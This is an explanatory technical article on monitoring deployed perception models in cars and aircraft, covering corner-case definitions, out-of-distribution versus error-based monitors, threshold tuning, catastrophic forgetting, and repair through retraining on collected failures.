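# Monitoring deployed perception models and repairing them with augmented corner-case data

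## How the monitoring and repair loop works

A perception model is a neural network that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. For instance, the object detector in a car takes a camera image and returns boxes, each with a class name such as "pedestrian" and a score between 0 and 1. Developers train the detector on a finite set of labelled images, which cannot prepare it for every image it will receive in use. Manufacturers therefore collect the missing cases after deployment. A runtime monitor checks the model during use and flags inputs for which its predictions should not be trusted. People label these inputs, the developers train the model further on them, and the new version replaces the old one.

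The car industry calls this arrangement a data engine or data flywheel. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, define it as a pipeline that finds mispredictions or labelling errors in production, sends them back for relabelling, then retrains and redeploys the model. Training on new failures can destroy older skills, so the loop does not automatically lead to the progressively improving model and dataset they describe. Much of the loop exists to catch this loss of skills before release.

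### One image through the loop

Suppose a car approaches a crossing at dusk and a person with a wheeled walking frame is on the road. The training images included thousands of pedestrians but hardly any walking frames. The detector returns a single box labeled "bicycle" with a score of 0.45.

The first steps of the loop run on the vehicle and must roughly keep pace with the camera, which at 30 frames a second leaves about 33 milliseconds per frame. The detector makes its prediction, the monitor computes its own score for the frame, and if that score crosses a threshold, the monitor raises a warning. The system's designers decide what the warning triggers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes two immediate responses, calling a human operator and switching to a safe fallback with reduced performance, which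 for a car could mean slowing down. A vehicle can also run checks later in the chain. Waymo's robotaxis have a separate onboard layer that verifies the driving model's proposed trajectories, according to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025).

The vehicle must also decide whether to keep the frame, since it cannot store and transmit everything. In *From Big Data to Fast Data*, Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026) classify the usual recording triggers. Some apply simple rules to raw signals, like the thresholds a crash recorder uses to detect an accident. Others respond to content, such as a match between the image and a text description. A third kind responds to a gap between expected and observed behaviour. In shadow mode, for example, software runs alongside whoever is driving, without controlling the car, and the car records the moments where the two differ. Reis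 and colleagues object that most triggers judge each frame by itself or against a reference that stays fixed until the next retraining, so the thousandth walking frame triggers a recording as readily as the first. They propose that the vehicle keep a running summary of the dataset and store a frame only if it brings the collection closer to a stated target. They leave testing this in real driving to future work.

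Everything after storage happens offline, over days or longer. An annotator draws the correct box and labels it "pedestrian". One labelled image will not change much, so the developers use augmentation to make more training examples, altering or generating images whose labels are known. They can darken the picture or add rain and keep the label, or use a generative model to place walking frames in other streets. In a qualitative comparison, Reis and colleagues rate simulation and generative AI good on cost and control but poor at covering rare events, partly because both depend on real recordings for reference. They rate real driving as only middling on rare events.

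The next step is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on another, usually smaller, dataset. A regression test then compares the result with the deployed checkpoint, the saved version of the model in service. The test has to cover both walking frames and the many images that the old version already handled. *DriveFoundry* (2026), a training loop for driving models, evaluates the updated model by checking related cases and collects failures for the next round. Hodge and colleagues want independent testers to verify a safety-critical model before deployment. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) gives twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before major changes, including safety-relevant software updates.

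Waymo's own loop is similar, though it repairs driving behaviour and not only perception. An AI "critic" flags poor driving in the fleet's logs. The company then generates better behaviour for the same events as training data, and tests the retrained driver in simulation before its safety review. The simulation is closed-loop, meaning that the surrounding traffic reacts when the simulated car brakes or swerves (Waymo, 2026). Waymo also divides the work between vehicle and data centre. Its large "teacher" models are too big to run on the vehicle, so it trains smaller "student" models from them. Waymo does not report how many events were flagged or how many fixes failed, so its account shows how a deployed loop is built but not how well it works.

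### Two definitions of a corner case

A corner case is a rare or difficult input or situation that the training data covers poorly. Researchers have made this definition precise in two different ways.

The older way starts from the driving situation. In 2021 Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, sorted corner cases into five levels, in rising order of how hard they are to detect:

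- Pixel level: a leaf on the windshield, or glare at the end of a tunnel.
- Domain level: heavy snow, or left-hand traffic for a system from continental Europe.
- Object level: a bear in a residential street. The walking frame belongs here as well.
- Scene level: known things in an odd place or number, such as a fallen tree on the road or a demonstration.
- Scenario level: events that unfold over several frames, such as a person stepping out from behind a parked construction trailer.

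*One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) uses a similar scheme and adds a scene-level case, people on a billboard. A test team can stage and record the situations in lists like these, and Breitenstein and colleagues wrote their examples with that in mind.

The lists leave out the model's training data. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (October 2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, point out that the older scheme counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some automated systems sold by BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. Their definition therefore starts from the data. Let P be the distribution of images x and labels y that the model saw in training. A new example is a corner case if and only if P(x, y) ≈ 0. It is a *semantic* corner case if the label is new but the image as a whole looks normal (the bear), and a *covariate* one if the labels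 are known but the whole image looks different (the snow).

They tested the covariate half on Cityscapes, a set of urban street images without bad weather. Their detector estimates how densely the training images cluster around a new image in the network's internal feature space. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen odd image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would score 50 percent. For artificial fog at three increasing densities, AUROC was 67.8, 87.2 and 98.5 percent, while the accuracy of one segmentation network fell from 58.8 to 56.2 to 51.9. Thin fog was hard to flag but did little harm. This gives some support to the idea that images farther from the training data are more dangerous, but the correlation rests on only three fog levels.

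Under this definition, an example stops being a corner case once developers add it to the training set or create it by augmentation. Schmidt and colleagues treat this as the way to resolve corner cases. Yet adding an image to the data does not ensure that the model learns it, so developers still need to test the retrained model. The definition also works on single images, so it cannot capture the person about to step out from behind the trailer, whom the camera cannot yet see. The situational list remains useful for such cases, which Schmidt and colleagues leave to later work.

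### Corner case, unfamiliar, uncertain, wrong

The image with the walking frame may be all of these at once, which makes them easy to confuse. Other images separate them.

A corner case can be a rare and dangerous situation that the detector still handles correctly. For example, a person has just stepped out from behind a trailer and is in full view. The detector was trained on many pedestrians and trailers, and it draws correct boxes around both with high confidence scores.

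An *unfamiliar input*, known in the literature as an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, is one unlike those the training data was drawn from. For example, a snowy street is unfamiliar to a detector whose training images contain no snow, though the detector may still find every car. The street is also a corner case under the data-based definition, which gives "corner case" and "unfamiliar input" nearly the same meaning.

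Uncertainty is a number that estimates how uncertain a model's prediction is, because of noise in the input or a lack of training data. For example, motion might blur a speed-limit sign of a kind well represented in the training data, so that the model scores "30", the correct answer, at 0.5 and "80" at 0.4. Hodge and colleagues note that a vehicle may have to handle a blurred sign differently from a type of sign missing from the training data. A sharper frame can resolve uncertainty caused by blur, but it will not help when the training data lacks that type of sign.

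A model can misread a sign with a confidence score of 0.95 even when the sign stands in clear daylight and the training set included similar images. According to Hodge and colleagues, this occurs when developers choose the training settings that give the best overall score and the resulting model happens not to have learned that particular sign.

Some papers combine these categories. *Corner Case Data Description and Detection* (Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues, 2021) defines a corner case as any input that the model misclassifies or would misclassify after a very small change. By that definition, the misread sign is a corner case and the correctly detected pedestrian is not.

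### Where a monitor looks

Correct labels aren't available at runtime, so a monitor must detect wrong predictions from indirect signs. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, a November 2025 survey by Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, groups monitors by whether they check the model's input, internal activations or output. One input method trains a second network to reconstruct normal images and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign that an image is unusual. Activations are the numbers computed by the model's hidden layers. A monitor can store the range of values each neuron took during training and flag an image that pushes a neuron outside its range. An output monitor can check, for example, how evenly the model spreads its scores over the classes. According to the survey, input monitors catch obvious anomalies but struggle with subtle ones. Activation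 monitors give more insight into the cause of an error but often need a lot of computation. Output monitors are simple but fail when the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, which networks tend to do on unfamiliar images. The survey concludes that no single monitor covers all the risks.

### Why training on failures alone causes forgetting

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels. For weights w, O(w) is the average loss on the old data and N(w) is the average loss on the newly collected failures. Fine-tuning on the failures minimises N(w) without including O(w), so nothing stops it from changing weights that the network needs for the old data.

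A model with a single weight w illustrates the effect. Suppose the old loss is O(w) = (w − 1)² and the new loss is N(w) = (w − 3)². The original training ended at w = 1, where O is zero. Fine-tuning on the failures moves w to 3, where N is zero but O has risen to 4. Minimising O(w) + N(w) gives w = 2, where each loss is 1.

With millions of weights, the old and new tasks need not conflict so completely. A small training step of size η on the new loss N changes the old loss O by about −η ∇O · ∇N, where ∇ denotes the gradient, the direction of steepest increase. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative and the old loss goes up. If they are perpendicular, the old loss barely moves. Fine-tuning never computes ∇O, so whether the model keeps its old skills depends on chance and on how similar the tasks are.

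This damage, called catastrophic forgetting, can be very large. *Losing the name before the box* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained detectors with their fine-tuned versions. One of them, OWLv2, fell from 55.64 to 7.17 in average precision (a detection score out of 100) on everyday objects that the new task did not name. Accuracy on the new task rose, and its test set could not be used to detect the loss because it contained none of those objects. OWLv2 mostly lost the ability to name the objects, since it still placed a box on 78 percent of them, down from 98 percent.

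A somewhat larger set of new examples does not help by itself either. *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* (2026) reports how much fine-tuning lowers mean average precision (mAP), the usual detector score averaged over object classes. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, the average drop was 49.1 points with five examples per new class and 51.3 points with ten or twenty.

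Bui and colleagues cite 2024 work by Mai and colleagues, who traced much of the apparent loss to mismatched score scales between the fine-tuned classes and the rest, rather than to erased knowledge. Recalibration can correct this mismatch afterwards. Sometimes there is no measurable loss. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting* (2025) describes a YOLOv8 detector, fine-tuned to recognise fruit, that kept its original output layers for COCO beside the new ones. Its COCO score stayed at about 36.7 percent mAP even when the training changed many of the shared layers. This result covers only one model and one task, but it is consistent with the arithmetic, in which a missing term allows forgetting without making it inevitable.

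### Three ways to update

Developers who have a batch of labelled failures can fine-tune on that batch alone. This is the quickest option, but it does nothing to preserve performance on the old data. They can also retrain on old and new data together, minimising a weighted sum of O and N. This protects old skills as far as the old data represents them, but it requires storing all of that data and training for much longer. Where the two datasets favour different values for the same weights, joint training produces a compromise, as the one-weight example shows.

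A fleet, however, sends back failures every week. Incremental retraining updates a model repeatedly as new data arrives, instead of training it once. Each stage can use only the new data or mix in stored earlier examples, a technique called replay. Without replay, the training objective in the third stage includes neither the first batch nor the second, and the model can lose more of its earlier performance with each release.

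*Demystifying Catastrophic Forgetting in Two-Stage Incremental Object Detector* (2025) gives a sense of how much the results of these options differ. In its COCO experiments, a detector learns 40 classes and then the other 40, or 70 and then the remaining 10. Plain fine-tuning on the second group caused catastrophic forgetting in both set-ups. With the 70–10 split, the paper's own method, which includes a form of replay, came close to joint training on all the classes. A car maker's updates usually look different, because the list of classes stays mostly the same while weather, places and rare objects change. The amount of forgetting in such experiments is therefore a poor guide to the amount on the road.

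## What a monitor should catch: unfamiliar inputs or wrong predictions

The monitor determines which images enter the repair loop. If it flags the wrong frames, annotators spend their time on images the model already handles, and many real failures never reach the training set. Much of the research on monitors aims to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, on the theory that a network is reliable on images like its training data and unreliable on others. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argued in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should instead catch wrong predictions, whatever the input looks like.

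The two camps mostly use the same monitors but disagree about which warnings count as correct.

### Four scores from one trained classifier

Take a network that sorts images into K classes. Its second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers h(x), the features of image x. The last layer turns these into K numbers z₁, …, z_K, known as logits, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

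p_k(x) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The simplest monitor warns when the classifier's highest class probability, called the maximum softmax probability, is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) and tested it separately on misclassified images and out-of-distribution ones. They cautioned that this probability by itself is a misleading measure of confidence.

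One reason is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 9, 4 and 3 give a maximum probability of 0.99, and so do logits of 4, −1 and −2, although the network responded much more strongly to the first image. The energy score keeps this information:

E(x) = −log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The energy is −9.0 for the first image and −4.0 for the second, and the monitor warns when energy is high. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu et al., 2020) gives a real example in which a familiar image and an unfamiliar one had nearly identical softmax probabilities, 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

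Energy is still a common starting point. Some classes receive larger logits than others on all images, so *TriScore* (2026) subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy. But *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared simple scores on several networks and found that softmax worked best on ResNet-50d, energy on MobileNetV3 and the largest raw logit on Swin Transformer.

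The Mahalanobis score uses the features h(x) instead of the logits. Let μ_k be the average feature vector of the training images in class k, and let C be the covariance matrix, which records how widely the features vary around those averages. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

D(x) = min over k of (h(x) − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_k)

The inverse matrix C⁻¹ measures each deviation against the normal spread. With a single feature whose standard deviation is 2, a deviation of 4 counts as (4/2)² = 4. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the same deviation counts as (4/0.5)² = 64. All classes share one covariance matrix because there are usually too few examples to estimate one for each class, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains. The original version, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial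 Attacks* (2018), also slightly changes the image and combines the scores of several layers. Guérin and colleagues used only the last layer before classification.

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that records only whether each neuron is active (1) or inactive (0). After training, the developers run the training images through the network again and store the patterns that one layer produces for each class. Four neurons might give the pattern 1011. In use, the monitor compares each new pattern with those stored for the predicted class and warns if it differs from every one of them in more than γ positions, a threshold the developers choose. If 1011 is the only stored pattern and γ is 1, the pattern 1001 passes and 0001 triggers a warning. The data structure that stores the patterns can handle only around 200 neurons in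 practice, so in wide layers the method monitors only the neurons that most affect the predicted class.

A related monitor, Outside-the-Box, checks whether an image's features fall within stored ranges. These ranges form boxes around the training images in feature space, and the monitor needs no separate threshold.

### Why unfamiliar and wrong are different targets

Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs x for which f(x) is the true answer. Inputs outside this set are out-of-model-scope (OMS), and a perfect OMS monitor flags all of them and nothing else. Whether an input is OMS depends on the particular model, whereas whether it is OOD depends only on the training data and the task. Once retraining enables a detector to recognise walking frames, they are no longer out of scope and the monitor should stop flagging them.

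The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is also hard to draw. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. As the brightness factor rose from 1 to 4, their network's accuracy fell from 93.7 percent to 80.4, 55.2 and then 37.9 percent. At a factor of 2, the images look different from the training data, but the network still classifies about four in five correctly. Experimenters have to choose a cut-off for unfamiliar images, but anyone can check whether a prediction is right by comparing it with the image's label.

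Even if the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs were completely clear, a perfect OOD monitor would still warn about the snowy street in which the detector finds every car, and it would give no warning about the sign that the model misreads in clear daylight. The first mistake makes the system stop or slow down unnecessarily, which reduces its availability. The second lets a dangerous error through.

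To find out how much this matters in practice, Guérin and colleagues simulated such a perfect OOD monitor. They paired each of three familiar datasets (CIFAR10, the similar 100-class CIFAR100, and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers) with nine sets of unfamiliar images: three with new classes, three with the familiar images brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three with adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes meant to make the network fail. Testing two network designs on each pairing gave 54 scenarios.

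They simulated a monitor that identified unfamiliar images perfectly and measured its recall, the share of wrong predictions that it caught. Median recall was below 0.93 for new classes, where OOD detection should do best because the network is always wrong, and lower still for altered images and attacks. Precision, the share of warnings that were about wrong predictions, was perfect for new classes but clearly lower for altered images and attacks, since the networks classified many altered images correctly.

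The share of errors that a perfect OOD monitor misses depends on how many unfamiliar images are in the test. Suppose a network misclassifies 7 percent of familiar images. In a test with 100 familiar and 100 new-class images, the monitor catches 100 of the 107 errors and misses about 7 percent. If only one image in a hundred belongs to a new class, there are about 793 errors in 10,000 images, and the monitor catches 100 of them, or 13 percent. On a road where new objects are rare, a monitor that only detects unfamiliarity would miss most of the failures.

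### How the ranking changed

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors: softmax, energy, the Mahalanobis score, Outside-the-Box, and softmax and energy each combined with ReAct, a method that clips unusually high activations. They scored each monitor twice on the same 54 scenarios, once for rejecting unfamiliar images and once for rejecting wrong predictions. They then tested every pair of monitors for a significant difference.

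Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall when the target was wrong predictions, but not when it was unfamiliar images. The benefit of ReAct was also clearer in the error test. A developer who chose a monitor from an OOD benchmark could therefore pass over the one that misses the fewest errors. However, the comparison is generous to monitors that need a threshold. The experimenters set each threshold to the value that gave the best F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, and developers can't know that value in advance for a deployed system.

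The error-based view also led them to a small improvement in building monitors. Their CIFAR10 network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. A monitor meant to recognise familiar images should include those 127 among its normal examples, but one meant to catch errors should exclude them, because they enlarge the boxes around each class. Removing such images raised the average recall of a simple Outside-the-Box monitor from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at about 0.68.

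### The case for detecting unfamiliar inputs

An evaluation based on errors needs labelled images, so it only covers the kinds of failure that someone has already collected. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a traffic-sign network trained on pictures from Nevada that then encounters a European sign, or a billboard with an elephant. No test set contains everything that might turn up. Azeem and colleagues note that mathematical proof is essentially infeasible for networks of practical size and mostly covers small variations around known images. It might guarantee correct behaviour under noise or rain, but not on an unfamiliar image such as the elephant billboard. They conclude that a safe system must at least recognise unfamiliar inputs and treat the network's answer as unreliable, however high its confidence.

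From this standpoint, a warning about an unfamiliar image is not a false alarm even if the prediction turns out to be correct, because the developers had no evidence that it would be. For example, it is sensible for a car to slow down in a kind of fog it was never tested in, even if its detector finds every pedestrian.

Nobody can test the monitor on every unfamiliar input either, and success on one kind is little evidence that it will succeed on another. Azeem and colleagues built a tool that compares 19 monitors and ran it on a network for handwritten digits. They measured AUROC, on which guessing scores 50 percent. GradNorm was the best at detecting images with added noise, scoring 89 percent. On images with inverted colours it scored 0, meaning it rated every inverted image as more normal than every ordinary one. The Mahalanobis score reached 66 percent on the noisy images and 100 percent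 on the inverted ones.

Training a monitor on examples of unfamiliar images has a similar limit. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) analyses a version of the energy method that trains the network to give such examples high energy, and proves that the ideal result is equivalent to a classifier that separates the training images from the chosen unfamiliar ones. Such a monitor can recognise those unfamiliar images very well without having learned anything about the model's mistakes on familiar images.

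Guérin and colleagues accept part of the case for OOD detection, since they recommend including unfamiliar images in error-based tests. The remaining dispute is over how to count a correct answer to an unfamiliar input, which depends on the consequences of stopping. A drone that can hover safely for a minute can treat such answers as luck, but an aircraft a few seconds from touchdown may not be able to.

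### Setting a threshold without knowing the threat

To turn a score into a warning, developers must choose a threshold before they know what will go wrong. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) tests how well this works. The basic procedure is to compute the score for a set of labelled images, sort the scores, try a threshold at each position, and keep the one that gives the best result.

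Choosing the monitor settings with the best F1 can produce a monitor that rejects everything. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, or 2PR/(P + R). If 80 percent of the predictions in the tuning set are wrong, a monitor that rejects everything has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and a seemingly good F1 of 0.89. In early trials, tuning by F1 led the monitor to reject every image in 116 of 864 cases. Dang and colleagues therefore also used the g-mean, the square root of recall times specificity, where specificity is the share of correct predictions that the monitor accepts. A monitor that rejects everything has a specificity of 0, so its g-mean is also 0. Their second remedy was to keep F1 but balance the numbers of right and wrong predictions in the tuning set.

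They used two networks, four monitors, and the same three image datasets and nine threats as Guérin and colleagues. For each combination, they tuned the threshold on four sets: familiar images alone, familiar images plus the threat the monitor would later be tested on, familiar images plus the other eight threats, and familiar images plus all nine.

Knowing the threat gave the best results. Developers rarely know it, and if they did, they would normally add the examples to the training data. Without that knowledge, the best policy was to tune on familiar images alone and maximise the g-mean. This gave a better g-mean than the best policy that also used the eight other threats, and a statistically equal F1. The policy works because the tuning set contains the network's mistakes on familiar images. If only unfamiliar images count as targets, the set has no positive examples, and the developer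 can do little more than choose how many familiar images to reject.

Many researchers set the threshold to accept 95 percent of the correct predictions. Dang and colleagues found that this rule produced fewer false alarms than tuning the threshold by g-mean, but it also caught fewer errors and scored worse on both F1 and g-mean.

One of their examples, which they chose because its results varied so much, uses the Mahalanobis score on CIFAR10 images under an adversarial attack. With a threshold tuned by g-mean on familiar images, the monitor caught 90.9 percent of the errors and accepted 68.1 percent of the correct predictions. Adding the eight other threats to the tuning set changed these figures to 61.3 and 84.3 percent. The AUROC was 0.848 both times because it averages over all thresholds, so a published AUROC does not show whether a monitor will miss about a tenth of the errors or more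 than a third.

### Why most warnings can be false

Even a monitor with a good threshold can raise mostly false alarms if the model it monitors is usually right. Suppose that 1 percent of a model's predictions are wrong, and that the monitor flags 95 percent of the wrong predictions and 5 percent of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 predictions, 100 are wrong and 9,900 are correct. The monitor flags 95 of the wrong ones and 495 of the correct ones, so about 16 percent of its 590 warnings are real errors.

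The general formula, for an error rate e, a recall R and a false-alarm rate a, is

share of genuine warnings = eR / [eR + (1 − e)a]

For half of the warnings to be genuine in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to just under 1 percent. The problem is harder to see in tests where the model makes many errors. In the CIFAR10 example from Dang and colleagues, 49 percent of the warnings were genuine under the first threshold, but about a quarter of all predictions in that test were wrong. With the same recall and false-alarm rate but an error rate of 1 percent, fewer than 3 percent of the warnings would be genuine.

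Whether 16 percent is good enough depends on what a warning triggers. At 30 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent produces about 1.5 false warnings a second, too many for a car to brake at each one. The same monitor is useful for collecting training images, because an annotator finds an error in about one in six flagged frames, compared with one in a hundred frames picked at random.

Counting wrong predictions is closer to measuring safety than counting unfamiliar images, but it leaves out what the rest of the system does with each warning. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) tested a monitor in 53 versions of a simulated driving scene in which a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, with image faults such as smoke, rain and sun flare. The monitor checked the contrast of the image and whether detected boxes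 jumped between frames. It caught about three quarters of the detection errors, and its false alarms affected only 6.5 percent of the frames. Without the monitor, the car hit the pedestrian in 15 percent of the runs, and the monitor prevented half of these collisions. But it also cut the car's driving time by 80 percent, because the first warning in a run stopped the car until the end.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

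Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied the competing approaches to one task. A small object detector, YOLOv5-n, had to find the runway in images of an aircraft's approach. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew any false box, and they required a closer match between the predicted and true boxes than usual.

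Their first monitor checks the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the system was designed for. It reads the aircraft's position and attitude from other sensors and warns if, for instance, the aircraft is more than three nautical miles from the runway or banks by more than 10 degrees. Their OOD monitor uses only the image. It measures brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges, and warns if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. The OMS monitor draws boxes around the detector's outputs for correct training detections, as Outside-the-Box does.

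Dario and colleagues thus use the labels to classify monitors by their input, whereas Guérin and colleagues use them for ways of judging a monitor. The landing study applies the error-based test to all three of its monitors, using measures from Guérin and colleagues: the share of all images where the detector was wrong and the monitor rejected the image, the share where the detector was wrong and the monitor accepted it, and the share where the detector was right but the monitor rejected it.

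The detector failed on 20.2 percent of ordinary test images. The ODD monitor caught errors on 4.6 percent of all images and raised false alarms on 15.9 percent. The table gives the results for the other two monitors and includes a selection of the corrupted images that Dario and colleagues tested next. Each figure is a percentage of all images in its row.

| Test images | Detector wrong | OOD monitor: errors caught | OOD monitor: false alarms | OMS monitor: errors caught | OMS monitor: false alarms |
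|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.2 | 4.1 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Light fog | 24.2 | 8.9 | 31.1 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| Light noise | 31.9 | 31.9 | 67.9 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| Heavy noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

On ordinary images the two monitors caught almost the same number of errors, but the OOD monitor raised more than twice as many false alarms. About 21 percent of its warnings were correct, compared with 38 percent for the OMS monitor. Since the detector was wrong on 20.2 percent of the images, random warnings would have done nearly as well as the OOD monitor's. Among familiar-looking images, unusual brightness or texture hardly indicated which ones the detector would get wrong, which supports Guérin and colleagues.

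Heavy noise reversed the result. The detector failed on four out of five images, and the OOD monitor caught every failure while the OMS monitor caught about one in seventeen. Dario and colleagues attribute the OMS monitor's misses to its dependence on the detector, whose internal signals the noise also disturbs. This result is the study's best experimental evidence for a separate check on the input.

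The OOD monitor achieved it by rejecting all the noisy images, whether or not the detector was right. Under light noise it also rejected almost every image, though the detector was still right on two thirds of them. It works like a rule that bans camera-based landings in certain conditions, which is sensible when most predictions are wrong but discards many correct ones when most are right. The test also favoured the monitor, because brightness changes, blur, fog and noise directly alter the four properties it measures. A strange vehicle on a normally lit runway might not change any of them.

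With all three monitors in series, the system rejected 48 percent of the errors on ordinary images, but it also needlessly rejected 31.1 percent of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that different kinds of monitors complement each other and that none yet keeps a safety-critical system available enough. The first conclusion looks weaker than the second, because in their results the monitors together rejected 40.8 percent of the images, and a random selection of that size would have contained about 41 percent of the errors.

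### Checking for the features that the model uses

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that checks whether a network has found the information its task requires in the image. The network locates the four corners of a runway, from which a landing system can calculate the aircraft's position. The proposal responds to European Union Aviation Safety Agency guidance that calls for monitoring a network's internal representation of the situation as well as its input and output.

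The network divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch by 384 numbers. Valentin and colleagues approximate each description as a sum of at most eight patterns, called atoms, from a learned dictionary of 512. They sort the atoms by how often each appears in the dataset's four image sources, which are two simulators and two sources of satellite images. Atoms that appear about equally often in all four count as content, such as a runway edge or a threshold marking, and those concentrated in some of them count as style, such as the colour palette of one satellite source. The network's final layer placed 82 percent of its weight on content atoms.

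For the monitor, let a_j be 1 if atom j is present in a summary of the patches that the network used, and 0 otherwise. The estimated probability that the image is usable is

p = σ(b + β₁a₁ + … + β₅₁₂a₅₁₂)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The training procedure forces b to be zero or negative and every β_j to be zero or positive, so an atom can add to the trust in a prediction but never reduce it. A penalty on the weights removes most of the atoms. With the 34 that remained, the monitor distinguished images with a runway from images without one at an AUROC of 0.96. It can also report which expected atoms were absent, a more useful hint for someone collecting new training images than a bare distance score.

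Valentin and colleagues also call their target "out-of-model-scope", but they use the term for inputs that lack the required features, not for wrong predictions. They test only the easiest case, in which all four runway corners lie outside the image. The monitor was also trained on such images, and Dang and colleagues found that thresholds work best under that condition. The harder failures occur when the runway is visible and the network puts the corners in the wrong place. The network's median error was 1.9 pixels, but its mean error was 4.4 because a minority of difficult images, many with hidden or cut-off runways, had much larger errors. An error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres. The experiment did not measure whether the 34 atoms give any warning of these harder failures.

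## Predicting failures of a simulated car and of vehicle object detectors

The monitors described so far work on single images, each of which has a correct answer. Steering a car from camera images is different, because many slightly different steering angles keep the car on the road in a bend, and one poor angle does little harm if the next few correct it. Researchers who monitor steering networks therefore define failure as the car leaving the road or hitting something. A useful warning has to come a few seconds earlier, while there is still time to brake.

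### SelfOracle: a warning from badly rebuilt images

Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built an early monitor of this kind, SelfOracle, and presented it at a software engineering conference in 2020. It uses only the camera images and nothing from inside the driving network. A separate network, called an autoencoder, compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. Because the autoencoder learned from normal sunny driving alone, it rebuilds sunny scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. If an image x consists of n colour values and x′ is the rebuilt version, the reconstruction error is

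e = [(x₁ − x′₁)² + … + (xₙ − x′ₙ)²] / n

A single odd frame rarely causes a crash, so SelfOracle averages the errors of the last k frames before comparing them with a threshold. Developers can set the threshold without examples of failures. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate ε, fit a gamma distribution (a curve suited to positive numbers with a long upper tail) to the errors on normal images, and set the threshold so that a fraction ε of the distribution lies above it. In one of the paper's examples, the fitted distribution has shape 15, rate 392 and a mean of 0.038. The threshold is then about 0.056 for an ε of 5 percent and 0.065 for 1 percent.

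The test used a driving simulator from Udacity, an online school. Three neural networks drove the simulated car on three tracks, in sunshine and in seven altered conditions that combined darkness, rain, snow and fog. An alarm counted as a correct prediction only if it came roughly four to seven seconds before the failure.

With the best autoencoder and the 5 percent threshold, SelfOracle predicted 405 of 526 failures, or 77 percent. It raised false alarms in 11.9 percent of the harmless windows on the altered laps and 4.6 percent of those in sunshine. With the 1 percent threshold, it predicted 56 percent of the failures, and the false-alarm rates fell to 5.2 and 0.2 percent. The paper's results table does not support the introduction's claim of 77 percent with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent in normal conditions. DeepRoad, an older method that measures how far an image lies from a sample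 of training images, predicted only 33 percent of the failures at the 5 percent threshold.

Predictions remained almost as good six seconds before a failure. Stocco and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because the bad weather in their simulations built up gradually and was present for much of each lap. A monitor that only detects heavy rain would appear to predict any crash that happens in the rain. At the 77 percent setting, only 28 percent of alarms on the altered laps came before a failure, which supports their warning. Later work tried to reduce such false alarms by retraining the autoencoder.

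### ThirdEye: where the driving network looks

An autoencoder trained on sunny images is unlikely to detect a badly trained driving network on a sunny day. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) therefore takes its warning signal from the driving network itself. For each image, it computes an attention map, which shows how much the steering angle would change if each pixel changed slightly. It averages the maps of 20 copies of the image with random noise added, because a single map is erratic. In normal driving, the highlighted pixels lie mostly along the lane edges, but shortly before a failure more of them lie in the background.

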